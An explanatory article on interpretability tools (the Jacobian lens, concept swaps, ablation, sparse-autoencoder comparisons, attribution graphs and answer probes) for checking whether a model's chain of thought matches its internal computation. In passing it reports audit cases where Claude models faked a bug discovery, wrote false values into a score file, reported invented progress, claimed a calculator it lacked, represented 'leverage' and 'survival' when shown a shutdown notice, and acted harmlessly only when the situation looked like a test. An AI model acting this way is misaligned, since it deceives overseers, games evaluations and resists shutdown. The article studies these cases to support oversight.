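The Jacobian lens builds on an older method called the logit lens. The logit lens takes W_U, the matrix that produces the token scores after the last layer, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer. This works fairly well near the end of the model, but earlier layers represent information in a different form, so the method mostly produces noise there.

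Gurnee and colleagues correct for this with a matrix that translates from layer ℓ to the final layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Each derivative measures how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t would change the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. They average it over 1,000 stretches of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. This removes what is specific to one text and keeps the general tendency of an activation to lead to certain words, now or later. The readout for an activation h is then

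softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the rescaling that the model itself applies before W_U. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers usually look at the top 10 or 25.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and W_U scores "the" by the first and "spider" by the second. The activation at some layer is (3, 0.5), and the later layers on average swap the two numbers. The logit lens scores "the" at 3 and "spider" at 0.5. The Jacobian lens swaps the numbers first, so it scores "spider" at 3 and "the" at 0.5. Ignoring the rescaling, the softmax turns the Jacobian lens's scores into probabilities of 92% for "spider" and 8% for "the".

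The lens can only show concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension with a separate direction for each of about 12,700 words. It can show "blackmail" whole, but it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate concept. The lens also doesn't show how concepts are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. In roughly the first third of the layers, its lists are mostly noise, and in the last few they just show the model's predictions for the next token.

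The lens can read only a small part of an activation. Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations with the lens directions active at each point, typically about 25. Beyond what random directions would explain, these never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, points out that this doesn't mean 10 per cent of the model's dimensions or of its information. Still, a concept's absence from the lens output is weak evidence that the model isn't using it. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke the lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens output. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions.

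Different tools can give conflicting results for the same activation. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read JavaScript code and was told to imagine that it was Python. The researchers had removed the part of a Python-code probe that the lens can read. The instruction raised "python" strongly in the lens but barely moved this probe. In contrast, a sentence in the past tense moved the probe for tense by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

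| Tool | What it needs | What it misses | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples of one concept | Concepts nobody labelled | To check for a suspected influence |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many activations, expensive training, and labels afterwards | Concepts that its dictionary splits, merges or mislabels | To search for unexpected concepts, including ones with no one-word name |
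| Jacobian lens | The model's weights and one computation over a sample of text | Longer names, relations, and anything not in a form close to words | To get a quick list of words to compare with the chain |

### What the lens shows in Claude models

Many of the words the lens finds are in neither the prompt nor the output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the lens showed "ERROR" while Claude read code with a bug nobody had pointed out. In the staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early, "leverage" during the emails about the affair, and "survival" at the shutdown notice.

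In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, an automated auditor gave the model made-up search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. At positions within those results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model's reply didn't mention the results and reported invented progress in interpretability. Nothing in the reply indicated that the model had represented the results as fake.

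Gurnee and colleagues also turned the lens into a score for whether a model represents its situation as a test. The score is the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared it with a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into written descriptions, at the start of Opus 4.6's turns in audit transcripts. Of about 94,000 positions, the autoencoder flagged 198 as showing awareness of a test that the model didn't mention. The lens score separated these from a sample of the rest with an AUROC of 0.85. Flagged positions are rare enough that most high-scoring positions would probably be false alarms, so the score is better suited to comparing sets of transcripts than to judging single positions. When they rewrote test prompts to look like real use, the average score fell in all 11 sets of tests, and the fall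 was statistically significant in eight.

Most of the paper's readouts come from prompts or single answers. Only a few come from a model reasoning in writing, including two from an audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the text changed direction and "fake" at the verb "add", before the text contained any word suggesting deception. "Fake" stayed on the list while the text alternated between inventing a bug and making another real attempt. In the other case, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system as it was supposed to. The lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided on the edit. The researchers selected these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often something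 can be read from the activations before it appears in the text.

The paper also covers a longer chain, in which a model works on a geometry problem whose answer is 24. The model repeatedly derives 24 but keeps writing 48, and finally answers 48. An automated investigator used lens readouts to judge three claims about what was happening inside the model. On this transcript and three of the other five, it did about as well as an investigator that used the natural-language autoencoder. But the verdicts treated as correct came from earlier work with the autoencoder, so this shows that the two tools agree, not that either is accurate.

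On the remaining two transcripts, the lens did worse. In one, a reward function favors even numbers, the user asks for an odd one, and the model answers 42. The investigator had to decide whether the model registered that its answer achieved a hidden goal. The lens listed "reward", but the investigator couldn't tell from a list of separate words how the reward related to the answer. The investigator scored 4.5 out of 10 on this transcript with the lens and 10 with the autoencoder's full sentences.

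### The workspace interpretation and open models

Gurnee and colleagues interpret their findings through global workspace theory, which holds that the brain processes most information in separate specialised systems and broadcasts a small selection to all of them. They argue that the concepts the lens can read play the role of this selection in a language model. If so, the lens would be well suited to finding the concepts a model uses for deliberate reasoning, but would miss routine processing.

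Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark but list differences from the brain. Their theory predicts that information enters the workspace suddenly and completely, which an early draft of the paper had not shown. The researchers then gave the model blends of two country names. The early layers reflected the mixture, but from about a third of the way through, the activations settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 concepts was high compared with the three or four items in human working memory, and that the method might count related words separately. Later tests supported this. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and one or two in any single layer.

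They also point out that the brain's workspace depends on loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass, although a model gets a kind of loop by reading back its own chain of thought.

Dehaene helped develop the theory, and the commentary grew out of exchanges with one of the paper's authors while the work was still changing, so it is informed criticism but not an independent test. Part of the evidence also follows from the method. The lens finds directions by their effect on the model's words, so the model should be able to report the concepts the lens finds, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Their stronger evidence comes from experiments that replaced one concept with another.

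Anthropic has released its code, and Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the internals of models, offers ready-made lenses for dozens of open models. *J-Space* tries one on Gemma-3-4b, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The word "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, followed by words such as "legs" and "claws". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. The example uses one prompt on a pretrained model that wrote no chain of thought, and the article doesn't report changing the concept. The result shows that the readout can work outside Anthropic but doesn't test the workspace interpretation.

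### Comparing the readout with the text

Suppose the running sum comes with a note saying that the answer key gives 49. The model writes "4 + 17 = 21; 21 × 2 = 42; 42 + 7 = 49. Rounding gives about 50, so this looks right." A researcher applies the lens throughout the chain, using the middle layers, and keeps the concepts that appear at several neighbouring layers or positions. They merge variants such as "key" and "keys". Someone who hasn't seen the readouts lists the concepts in the text. The results might look like this invented example:

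| Concept | Read inside | Written | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Yes | Yes | In both |
| 42 | Yes | Yes | In both |
| Answer key | Yes | No | Only inside |
| 4 | No | Yes | Only in the text |
| Rounding | No | Yes | Only in the text |

For concepts in both lists, it matters whether the researcher found them in the activations before or after the model wrote them. Once the model has written "21", the number will be in its activations simply because the model has read it. An earlier reading is better evidence that the text reflects something the model had already represented, though a reading from immediately before may only reflect the model's prediction of the next token.

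A concept that appears inside the model but not in its chain of thought may have influenced the answer, or it may have had no effect. "Spanish" was active in Sonnet 4.5 even during tasks that didn't depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues also found that mentioning a concept in the prompt made it appear in the lens on most trials, even while the model copied an unrelated sentence. The answer key would therefore probably appear whether or not it influenced the answer. As a baseline, the researcher can change the note so that it gives the key to a different question. If "key" is just as strong, its presence does little to explain why the model answered 49. A concept that the prompt never mentions, such as "fake" in the staged scenario, is more informative.

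The same internal concept can also fall into different classes from one run to the next. Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning stated that the staged scenario was a test in 71 per cent of runs. The activations on a given prompt are the same in every run, because later text can't change them. If "fake" was active on that prompt, it would be in both lists in the runs where the model wrote that the scenario was a test, and only in the internal list in the others.

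Concepts that appear only in the text may be rationalisation, as the remark about rounding may be, or the lens may have missed them. When Gurnee and colleagues traced this sum in Sonnet 4.5 without a written chain, they found 21 but did not find the 4 among the lens concepts that fed into it, although the model can't get 21 without the 4. A probe trained to detect rounding would be a fairer test of that remark than checking whether rounding appears in a list of words.

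Reading the top 25 words at 15 layers and 40 positions gives 15,000 entries, many of them repeated, and a few are likely to match something in the text by chance. The researcher can estimate how many by comparing the same text with readouts from an unrelated question.

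## Changing a concept to see whether the answer follows

To test whether a concept read inside a model drives its answer, researchers change only that concept. They can exchange it for another concept (a swap), remove it (ablation), or copy it in from a different run (patching).

### How a swap works

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers exchanged "spider" for "ant". The lens gives every token a direction at each layer, and the swap uses the directions for these two:

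V = [v_spider v_ant]

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here h is the activation and V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Applying V⁺ to h gives c, the amounts of the two directions in h, and σ swaps those amounts.

Suppose each activation has three numbers, v_spider is (1, 0, 0) and v_ant is (0.6, 0.8, 0). An activation with 3 units of spider, 0.5 units of ant and an unrelated 2 in the third place is (3.3, 0.4, 2). After the swap, it has 0.5 units of spider and 3 of ant, so it becomes (2.3, 2.4, 2), with the unrelated 2 unchanged. The pseudoinverse matters because the two directions overlap. Projecting the original activation onto v_ant gives 2.3 instead of 0.5, because 1.8 of the 2.3 comes from spider.

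The researchers made this change at every token position across a band of middle layers, and the model's top answer went from 8 to 6. Ants have six legs, so the later layers had used the new concept correctly.

The concept can be in a different language from the answer. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the model answers 大 ("big"), and the lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). In another test, the model chose A or B after reading that its last choice had made it happy or sad, and the lens showed words like "repeat" or "switch". Swapping one set of words for the other reversed the choice in both directions.

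### How often the answer follows

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the spider test on 50 two-hop prompts, which require one unstated intermediate fact. They picked each replacement concept at random from the same category as the original and counted a trial as a success only if the model's top answer became the one that fitted the replacement. The success rate was 54 per cent in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

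In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept (such as "spider" for "ant") took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer ("8" for "6"), so the model was using the concept before it had the answer. If the concept swap worked by bringing in the new answer directly, because the direction for "spider" contained some of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

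They also tested how much of a concept's influence lies in the part that the lens can read. For this they needed a representation of each concept made without the lens. For China, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They approximated the result with 25 lens directions, which typically explained 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and called whatever was left the remainder. Then they ran swaps on a set of 90 two-hop prompts:

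| What they exchanged | Trials where the answer followed |
|---|---|
| The two lens directions, as in the spider test | 60% |
| The part of the representation that the lens can read | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the readable part held at its original value | 6% |

Changing the remainder may lead later layers to rebuild the new concept in readable form, so the last row shows the result when the researchers blocked that route. The remainder then had almost no effect, so a small part of the representation carried nearly all of the representation's influence on the answer. This supports using the lens to look for concepts the model uses to reach an answer, at least for short factual questions whose missing link has a one-word name.

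Similar experiments outside Anthropic have tested an easier kind of change. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) adds the direction for a concept such as "lightning" to the activations of Ouro-2.6B, a small model that runs its layers several times, and asks the model what it is thinking of. The stronger the addition, the higher "lightning" ranks among the possible answers. This shows that the direction affects what the model reports, which is a weaker result than showing that it changes the model's reasoning.

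### Tasks that ignore the swap

Swapping a concept does not affect some tasks, even though the concept is plainly relevant to them. Sonnet 4.5 went on writing Spanish after the swap to "French". When asked whether a Spanish passage switched languages partway through, it still detected the French sentence that the researchers had inserted, although its readable concept for the rest of the passage was now "French" too. Over eight passages, the swap had little effect on these two tasks, but answers that named the language or reasoned from it followed the swap on essentially every trial.

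A line-counting experiment shows the same difference with numbers. The model read text with lines of a fixed width, and the researchers replaced every count in the forties with the matching count in the sixties. The model still broke its lines in the same place when it continued the text. But when the researchers asked how long a line was, its answer changed from 46 to 65, and when they asked for the first letter of that number, its answer changed from F to S.

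In all these tasks the model was using the language or the line length somehow, so a swap that doesn't change the answer doesn't rule out that the model used the information. The model may have used it in a form that the lens directions don't capture. A successful swap is therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one.

Ablation can test the readable concepts all at once. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, across bands of layers of varying width. They kept any direction whose word was among the ten most likely outputs, since removing it would block the answer. Ablating the widest band reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from near perfect to near zero, but multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given passage were almost unaffected. Performance on translation, analogies, summaries and decoding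 a simple cipher fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

They also ran the ablation on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with and without a chain of thought. Accuracy fell substantially less with the chain. They attribute this to the model having less need to hold intermediate results internally when it writes them down, which fits Korbak and colleagues' view of the chain as working memory. This explanation also suggests that interventions will be harder to interpret in a long chain, because the model can read a concept back from its own text after the researcher has removed it.

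Ablation can also test concepts that a model represents but does not mention in its text. In some safety tests, removing concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" led to harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Recognising the test must therefore have been part of why the model had behaved harmlessly in those cases, which the readouts alone could not establish.

### Concepts shared with the direct answer

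Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of the concepts behind a chain of thought in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They have a model answer a question twice, once immediately and once after writing a chain. In both runs, they take the activation at the position where the model gives its answer and break it into features with the same sparse autoencoder. Features active in both runs are the shared concepts.

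Here is an invented set of feature strengths for the running sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7:

| Feature | Immediate answer | Answer after the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The number 21 | 2 | 3 |
| Doubling | 1 | 0 |
| The number 49 | 4 | 5 |
| Exam question | 1 | 1 |
| Checking | 0 | 2 |

Three measures describe the overlap. The cosine of the two columns takes the strengths into account and is 0.92. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared features (3) divided by the number active in either run (5), which gives 0.6. Recall is the total after-chain strength of the features active in the immediate answer, divided by their total strength in that answer. It is 9/8, or 1.125, so this measure can exceed 1 despite its name.

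To test whether the shared concepts matter, they remove them from the activation r behind the immediate answer and measure the fall in the answer's probability:

r′ = r − W_dec(a ⊙ m)

Δp = P(answer | r) − P(answer | r′)

Here a holds the feature strengths, m is 1 for shared features and 0 for all others, and W_dec is the autoencoder's decoder. If removing the features "21", "49" and "exam question" cuts the probability of 49 from 0.80 to 0.15, Δp is 0.65.

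They ran this on five open models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. These are the average drops over all layers for the largest model of each family:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

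The drop also depended on the layer. It usually peaked in the second half of the model but before the end, and in Llama it could differ by 0.3 between neighbouring layers.

### Are the shared concepts special?

Removing any large part of an activation might spoil an answer, so Wang and colleagues compared the shared features with others. These are their results on ARC-Easy:

| Removed from the immediate answer | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
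|---|---|---|
| The shared features | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Random features active in only one of the two runs | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Random features active only in the immediate answer | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| The same kind, matched for total size | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| The strongest features, as many as were shared | 0.94 | 0.37 |

The shared features clearly matter more than the unshared ones for Qwen, but the evidence for Llama is less convincing. Llama had 13.5 shared features on average but only 5.2 that were active in the immediate answer alone, so the third row cannot compare equal numbers of features. Removing those few features still caused a drop of 0.20, which is more per feature than removing the shared ones.

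In the last row, removing the strongest features does as much damage as removing the shared ones. The two sets may be largely the same, so a feature's strength may explain its effect just as well as the fact that it is shared.

Other checks gave better results. Removing additional features changed the average drop by at most 0.12. Keeping only the shared features fully restored the answer's probability on average, whereas keeping an equal number of random features restored 45 per cent of it. The researchers also looked for features that are shared on over 90 per cent of questions and so probably reflect the multiple-choice format. Excluding these left 87 per cent of the effect on average, but only 30 per cent for Llama on LogiQA.

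The amount of overlap only weakly predicts its effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues split the questions at the median on both the cosine measure and Δp. A question with high overlap had a 54 per cent chance of a high Δp, against about 50 per cent for any question, a lift (the ratio of the two) of 1.08. This limits what the comparisons between text and readouts in the previous section can show, because a chain can closely match the model's internal concepts even when those concepts have little to do with the answer.

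They also found influential concepts that the chain never mentions. In a LogiQA question about Chinese folk art, the shared features in Gemma-2-9B included one for Chinese names written in Latin letters and one for exam-style text translated from Chinese. The chain discusses only the decline of folk art. But the researchers removed all of a layer's shared features together, so a large Δp at that layer doesn't show which of them mattered. A reader would also hardly expect a chain to mention that the question sounds translated, though it would be much more troubling if the chain didn't mention a feature for "the professor said so".

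### Could a rationalisation score high?

Wang and colleagues interpret a high Δp as a sign of faithfulness and a value near zero as a possible sign of rationalisation. The opposite reading is at least as plausible in some cases. Suppose a model computes 49 as soon as it reads the sum, using 21 and 49, and only then writes "21, 42, 49". After the chain it still represents both numbers, either because it never dropped them or because it has just read them in its own text. They therefore count as shared, and removing them ruins the immediate answer, so Δp is high even though the chain played no part in producing the answer.

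The main measurement cannot rule this out, because it removes concepts from a run that contains no chain of thought. It shows that the immediate answer depends on concepts that are also active after reasoning. Wang and colleagues repeated the removal in the run with the chain, on the three multiple-choice tasks, and found similar drops. So the later answer depends on these concepts too, but they may have come from the question rather than the written steps.

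They tested whether the shared features might simply encode the letter of the chosen option, which is one version of this objection. Removing the features that respond to the letters A to D left 99.7 per cent of the effect. This check would not remove a feature for the content of the option, such as "folk culture needs protection", which could equally be present if the model chose its answer before any reasoning.

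The choice of questions makes the problem worse. Wang and colleagues kept only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without the chain, so that improvements from reasoning would not distort the comparison. This excludes every case where reasoning changed the answer, and those cases show most clearly that the chain has an effect.

The differences between tasks also support this interpretation. Δp is highest on ARC-Easy, where cutting the chain hardly ever changed the answers of Lanham and colleagues' chat model, and lowest on GSM8K, where written working helps most. This is partly because Δp can't be larger than the answer's original probability, and a model that must answer a word problem immediately is often unsure. When Wang and colleagues removed the strongest features on GSM8K, the probability of Qwen3-8B's answer fell by 0.19 without a chain and by 0.74 with one. A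 low Δp may therefore mean that the model needed to write out its reasoning, which is nearly the opposite of rationalisation.

Their examples of suspected rationalisation are mostly chains that make no sense. In one with a Δp of 0.18, Gemma-2-2B is asked what a student should measure to find the best soil for a plant. In its chain, the model proposes measuring the type of soil, rules out the other options as unrelated, and then picks one of them, the height of the plants. A reader can see this fault without examining the model's internals. A chain that reads well but had no influence on the answer is harder to detect, and a high Δp would not reveal it.

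Wang and colleagues describe their measure more narrowly, as a test of whether the answer after reasoning reuses concepts that matter to the direct answer. Read that way, the results show that the two answers often depend on shared internal concepts, at least in small models that can already answer without writing out their reasoning.

### Copying features out of a reasoning run

Instead of removing features, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, copied them from a reasoning run into a direct answer. If S is the set of features to copy, the patched strengths are

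f_patched = f_reasoning for features in S, and f_direct for the rest

They then decode these strengths into an activation, let the model finish, and record the change in the log-probability of the right answer. A rise would mean the copied features can help the model answer correctly, whereas Wang and colleagues use ablation to test whether the answer depends on them.

They used GSM8K problems and two small models. In Pythia-2.8B, copying just two features raised the log-probability of the right answer by more than 3. This makes the answer at least 20 times as likely, though it may still be very unlikely. In Pythia-70M, copying brought no reliable gain and often did harm. The authors conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful, but only in large enough models.

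The experiment doesn't support that conclusion well. For the reasoning run, the researchers put three worked examples before the question and took the activation at the prompt's last token, in the model's second layer. The model had not yet written a chain of thought, so they could not have tested whether it was faithful. The gain may come from the examples, which show the model what kind of answer to give.

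Random features also often worked better than those that differed most between the two runs. Chen, Plaat and van Stein suggest that useful information is spread over many features. But they trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, so feature 507 in one may not represent the same concept as feature 507 in the other. Copying feature strengths between them could therefore change the activation in ways unrelated to any concept. Wang and colleagues used a single autoencoder for both runs to avoid this mismatch.

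### Setting the text against the concept

To find out whether a chain names the concept behind an answer, a researcher has to make the chain and the concept differ. In the running sum, the researcher leaves "4 + 17 = 21" in the text but changes the model's internal value from 21 to 24. If the model continues from 24, it will answer 55.

The researcher has to set the text before changing the concept. In another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, Sonnet 4.5 thought of a sport and then named it, and replacing the concept "soccer" with "rugby" made it name rugby. Similarly, if the researcher made the swap before the model wrote its first step, the model would probably write 24, and the text and concept would agree again. The researcher therefore supplies the line with 21, makes the swap from that number onwards, and asks for the answer immediately, before the model can write anything that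 repairs the mismatch.

It is worth running all four combinations of text and concept:

| Written | Inside | Answer if it follows the concept | Answer if it follows the text | Answer if the model settled it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 21 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 21 | 24 | 55 | 49 | 49 |
| 24 | 21 | 49 | 55 | 49 |
| 24 | 24 | 55 | 55 | 49 |

An answer of 55 in the second row would mean that the internal number determined the answer, even though the printed digits were different. The two numbers match in the undisturbed run, so the line "4 + 17 = 21" would name a concept that drives the answer. This wouldn't show that the model had to write the line, because a model that did the sum internally before writing it down would also answer 55. Only the cutting test can show whether the model needed the text. Other replacements should follow the same pattern, such as an answer of 43 when the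 internal number is replaced with 18.

An answer of 49 is harder to interpret. The model may have settled on 49 before the swap, in which case it should also give 49 in the other rows. It may have used the written 21, which is still available to the early layers because the swap changes only the middle ones. If so, the third row should give 55. The model may also have recalculated 4 + 17 from the question, or the swap may not have changed the form in which the model stores the number.

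That last possibility is serious for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that each applied a different operation to the concept, and number words were among the hardest to swap. Number words were also the most weakly present in the lens before the swap, and weak presence predicted failure across the whole experiment. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the readable part of its activations, or it may use a representation of 21 that doesn't line up with the token "21".

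The line-counting experiment shows that number swaps can work when a question asks for the number, but the result can be slightly off. The swap should have turned 46 into 66, but the model answered 65. In the running sum, an error of one in the bracket would give 53 or 57 instead of 55, so counting only exact matches would be a mistake.

A country or an animal would therefore be a better first choice than a number. Researchers have already tested countries in cases where the text and the concept disagree, though only with short prompts. The prompts contained the word "France" and asked for its capital, language or continent. When the researchers swapped the model's internal concept of France for China, the model answered for China in each case. Across all four categories tested, the model's answer matched the swapped-in concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled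 the strength of the swap. So a changed concept can override a word that is still in the text, although it failed to in nearly half the trials even at double strength. Researchers could run the same test on a chain of thought that begins "The animal is a spider", swapping the internal concept to "ant" and checking whether the model answers 8 legs or 6.

A long chain gives the model many more chances to recover the original concept after a swap. If the chain mentions the spider five times, each mention reintroduces that concept at the first layer, so the researcher has to repeat the swap at every later position. The ablation on GSM8K intervened throughout written solutions, but it removed whichever concepts were most active and did not swap in a particular concept that contradicted the text.

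In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) apply the lens along whole chains written by Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models. They compare chains labelled faithful with chains labelled unfaithful for the same question, and identify the lens words that distinguish the two at each stage. Words tied to the question's content were typical of faithful chains throughout. In unfaithful chains these words faded early, and words about explaining and reporting replaced them. A classifier based on such patterns had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of about 0.74, where 0.5 is chance, compared with about 0.65 for the best alternative method on each model. Because the classifier learns from lens readings alone, it can flag suspicious chains but can't show whether the fading concepts affected the answer. The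 points where those concepts fade would be natural places to try a swap.

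## Do the concepts come in the order the text gives them?

A chain of thought also implies an order. A reader of "21, 42, 49" will assume that the model computed 21 first, then 42, then 49. But a chain can name the right concepts in a different order from the one in which the model computed them. This is most serious when the model reached the conclusion first and generated the steps afterwards.

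One concept can come before another by appearing in a lower layer during the computation for a single token, or by appearing at an earlier token in the chain. These two kinds of order need separate tests, because a model goes through all its layers for every token and could already represent 49 in its upper layers when it writes "21".

### Across the layers

Claude Opus 4.5 can calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without written steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the Jacobian lens to track 21, 42 and 49 through the model's layers at the last token of the prompt. On a scale where the layers run from 0 to 100, none of the three numbers appeared in roughly the first third. All three then rose together in the lens's ranking and separated around layer 71. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached it only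 in the final layers. Patching confirmed that the numbers affected the calculation at these same depths.

A chain that read "21, 42, 49" would therefore give the order of this computation correctly, even if the model didn't need to write it. The timing is fairly coarse, though, because the researchers sampled 25 layers and a gap of eight layers covers only about two readings. The joint rise before layer 71 also suggests that the model started computing 42 before it had finished computing 21.

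A model can do parts of a calculation in parallel, so the steps have no single order for the text to match. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Yet the model described carrying the one, as if it had done the steps in sequence.

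### A last word chosen first

In rhyming verse, the concept for a line's last word can appear in the model before it writes the earlier words. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". The lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line, and the model went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" inside the model, the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned last word had also influenced the word before it.

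Lindsey and colleagues found the same in Haiku. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model changed the middle of the next line to suit "habit". In 25 other poems, they added features for a chosen word at the line break, and the next line ended in that word 70 per cent of the time. The same kind of change at any other token did not affect the ending. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tool missed some plans.

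A chain of thought could work the same way, with the conclusion shaping the steps before it. But rhyming requires a writer to think about the end of the line, and most reasoning has no similar requirement, so this possibility needs testing on reasoning itself.

### Steps worked backwards from an answer

Lindsey and colleagues tested it with attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. To build one, they train a replacement for the parts of the model that process each position separately, using 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. The replacement uses the original model's attention patterns, and error terms account for whatever it fails to reproduce. The researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. They discard weak links and manually group features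 with related meanings.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to check it in the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the real model answered "Sacramento".

They applied this to three written solutions by Haiku. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it taking the square root of 64, as its text implied. In the second, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

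The third problem used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4. In the graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by, which reverses the order in the text. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, which supports this account. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the chain arrived at the new one each time. In the square-root problem, changing the suggestion did not change the result, although the model sometimes second-guessed itself.

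These cases show that a chain can reverse the order of the computation, but not how often this happens. The researchers chose them as examples and had a clear guess about what they would find. They estimate that attribution graphs give a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can't show why the model attended to the user's answer. Haiku was also an ordinary chat model from 2024, not a reasoning model trained by reinforcement to write long chains.

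### When the answer becomes readable

For long chains, researchers have mostly asked a simpler question: how early can a probe read the final answer from the activations? This invented example shows the probability that a probe gives to 49 as three models write the same 60-token chain:

| Written so far | Tokens | Model works it out in writing | Model guesses, then checks | Model settles at once |
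|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 4 + 17 = 21 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 21 × 2 = 42 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 42 + 7 = 49 | 30 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| "Wait, let me check", then the same steps | 60 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The share of the chain written after the answer has settled depends on the threshold for counting it as settled, so a reported share is hard to interpret without that threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, the first two models write half the chain after the answer has settled, and the third writes all of it. At 0.70, the second model also writes the whole chain after that point.

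In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. A linear probe on a single token did little better than guessing, so they used attention probes, which combine activations from the whole chain so far. They also had another language model read the same text and identify which answer, if any, the chain had reached. On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe was accurate from the beginning, and the other model reached similar accuracy only later in the chain. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

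They summarise this by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise. The average difference in slope for R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227. A difference near zero means that the two rise at about the same rate, but the probe could still be ahead by a constant amount.

The written order was misleading in R1's chain for a question about the term "New World Order". The probe was over 90 per cent confident in an answer before the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. The written order was about right for a question about Python. The probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in an older version of Python. At step 38 the text began discussing the difference between versions, and both the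 text and the probe switched to another answer.

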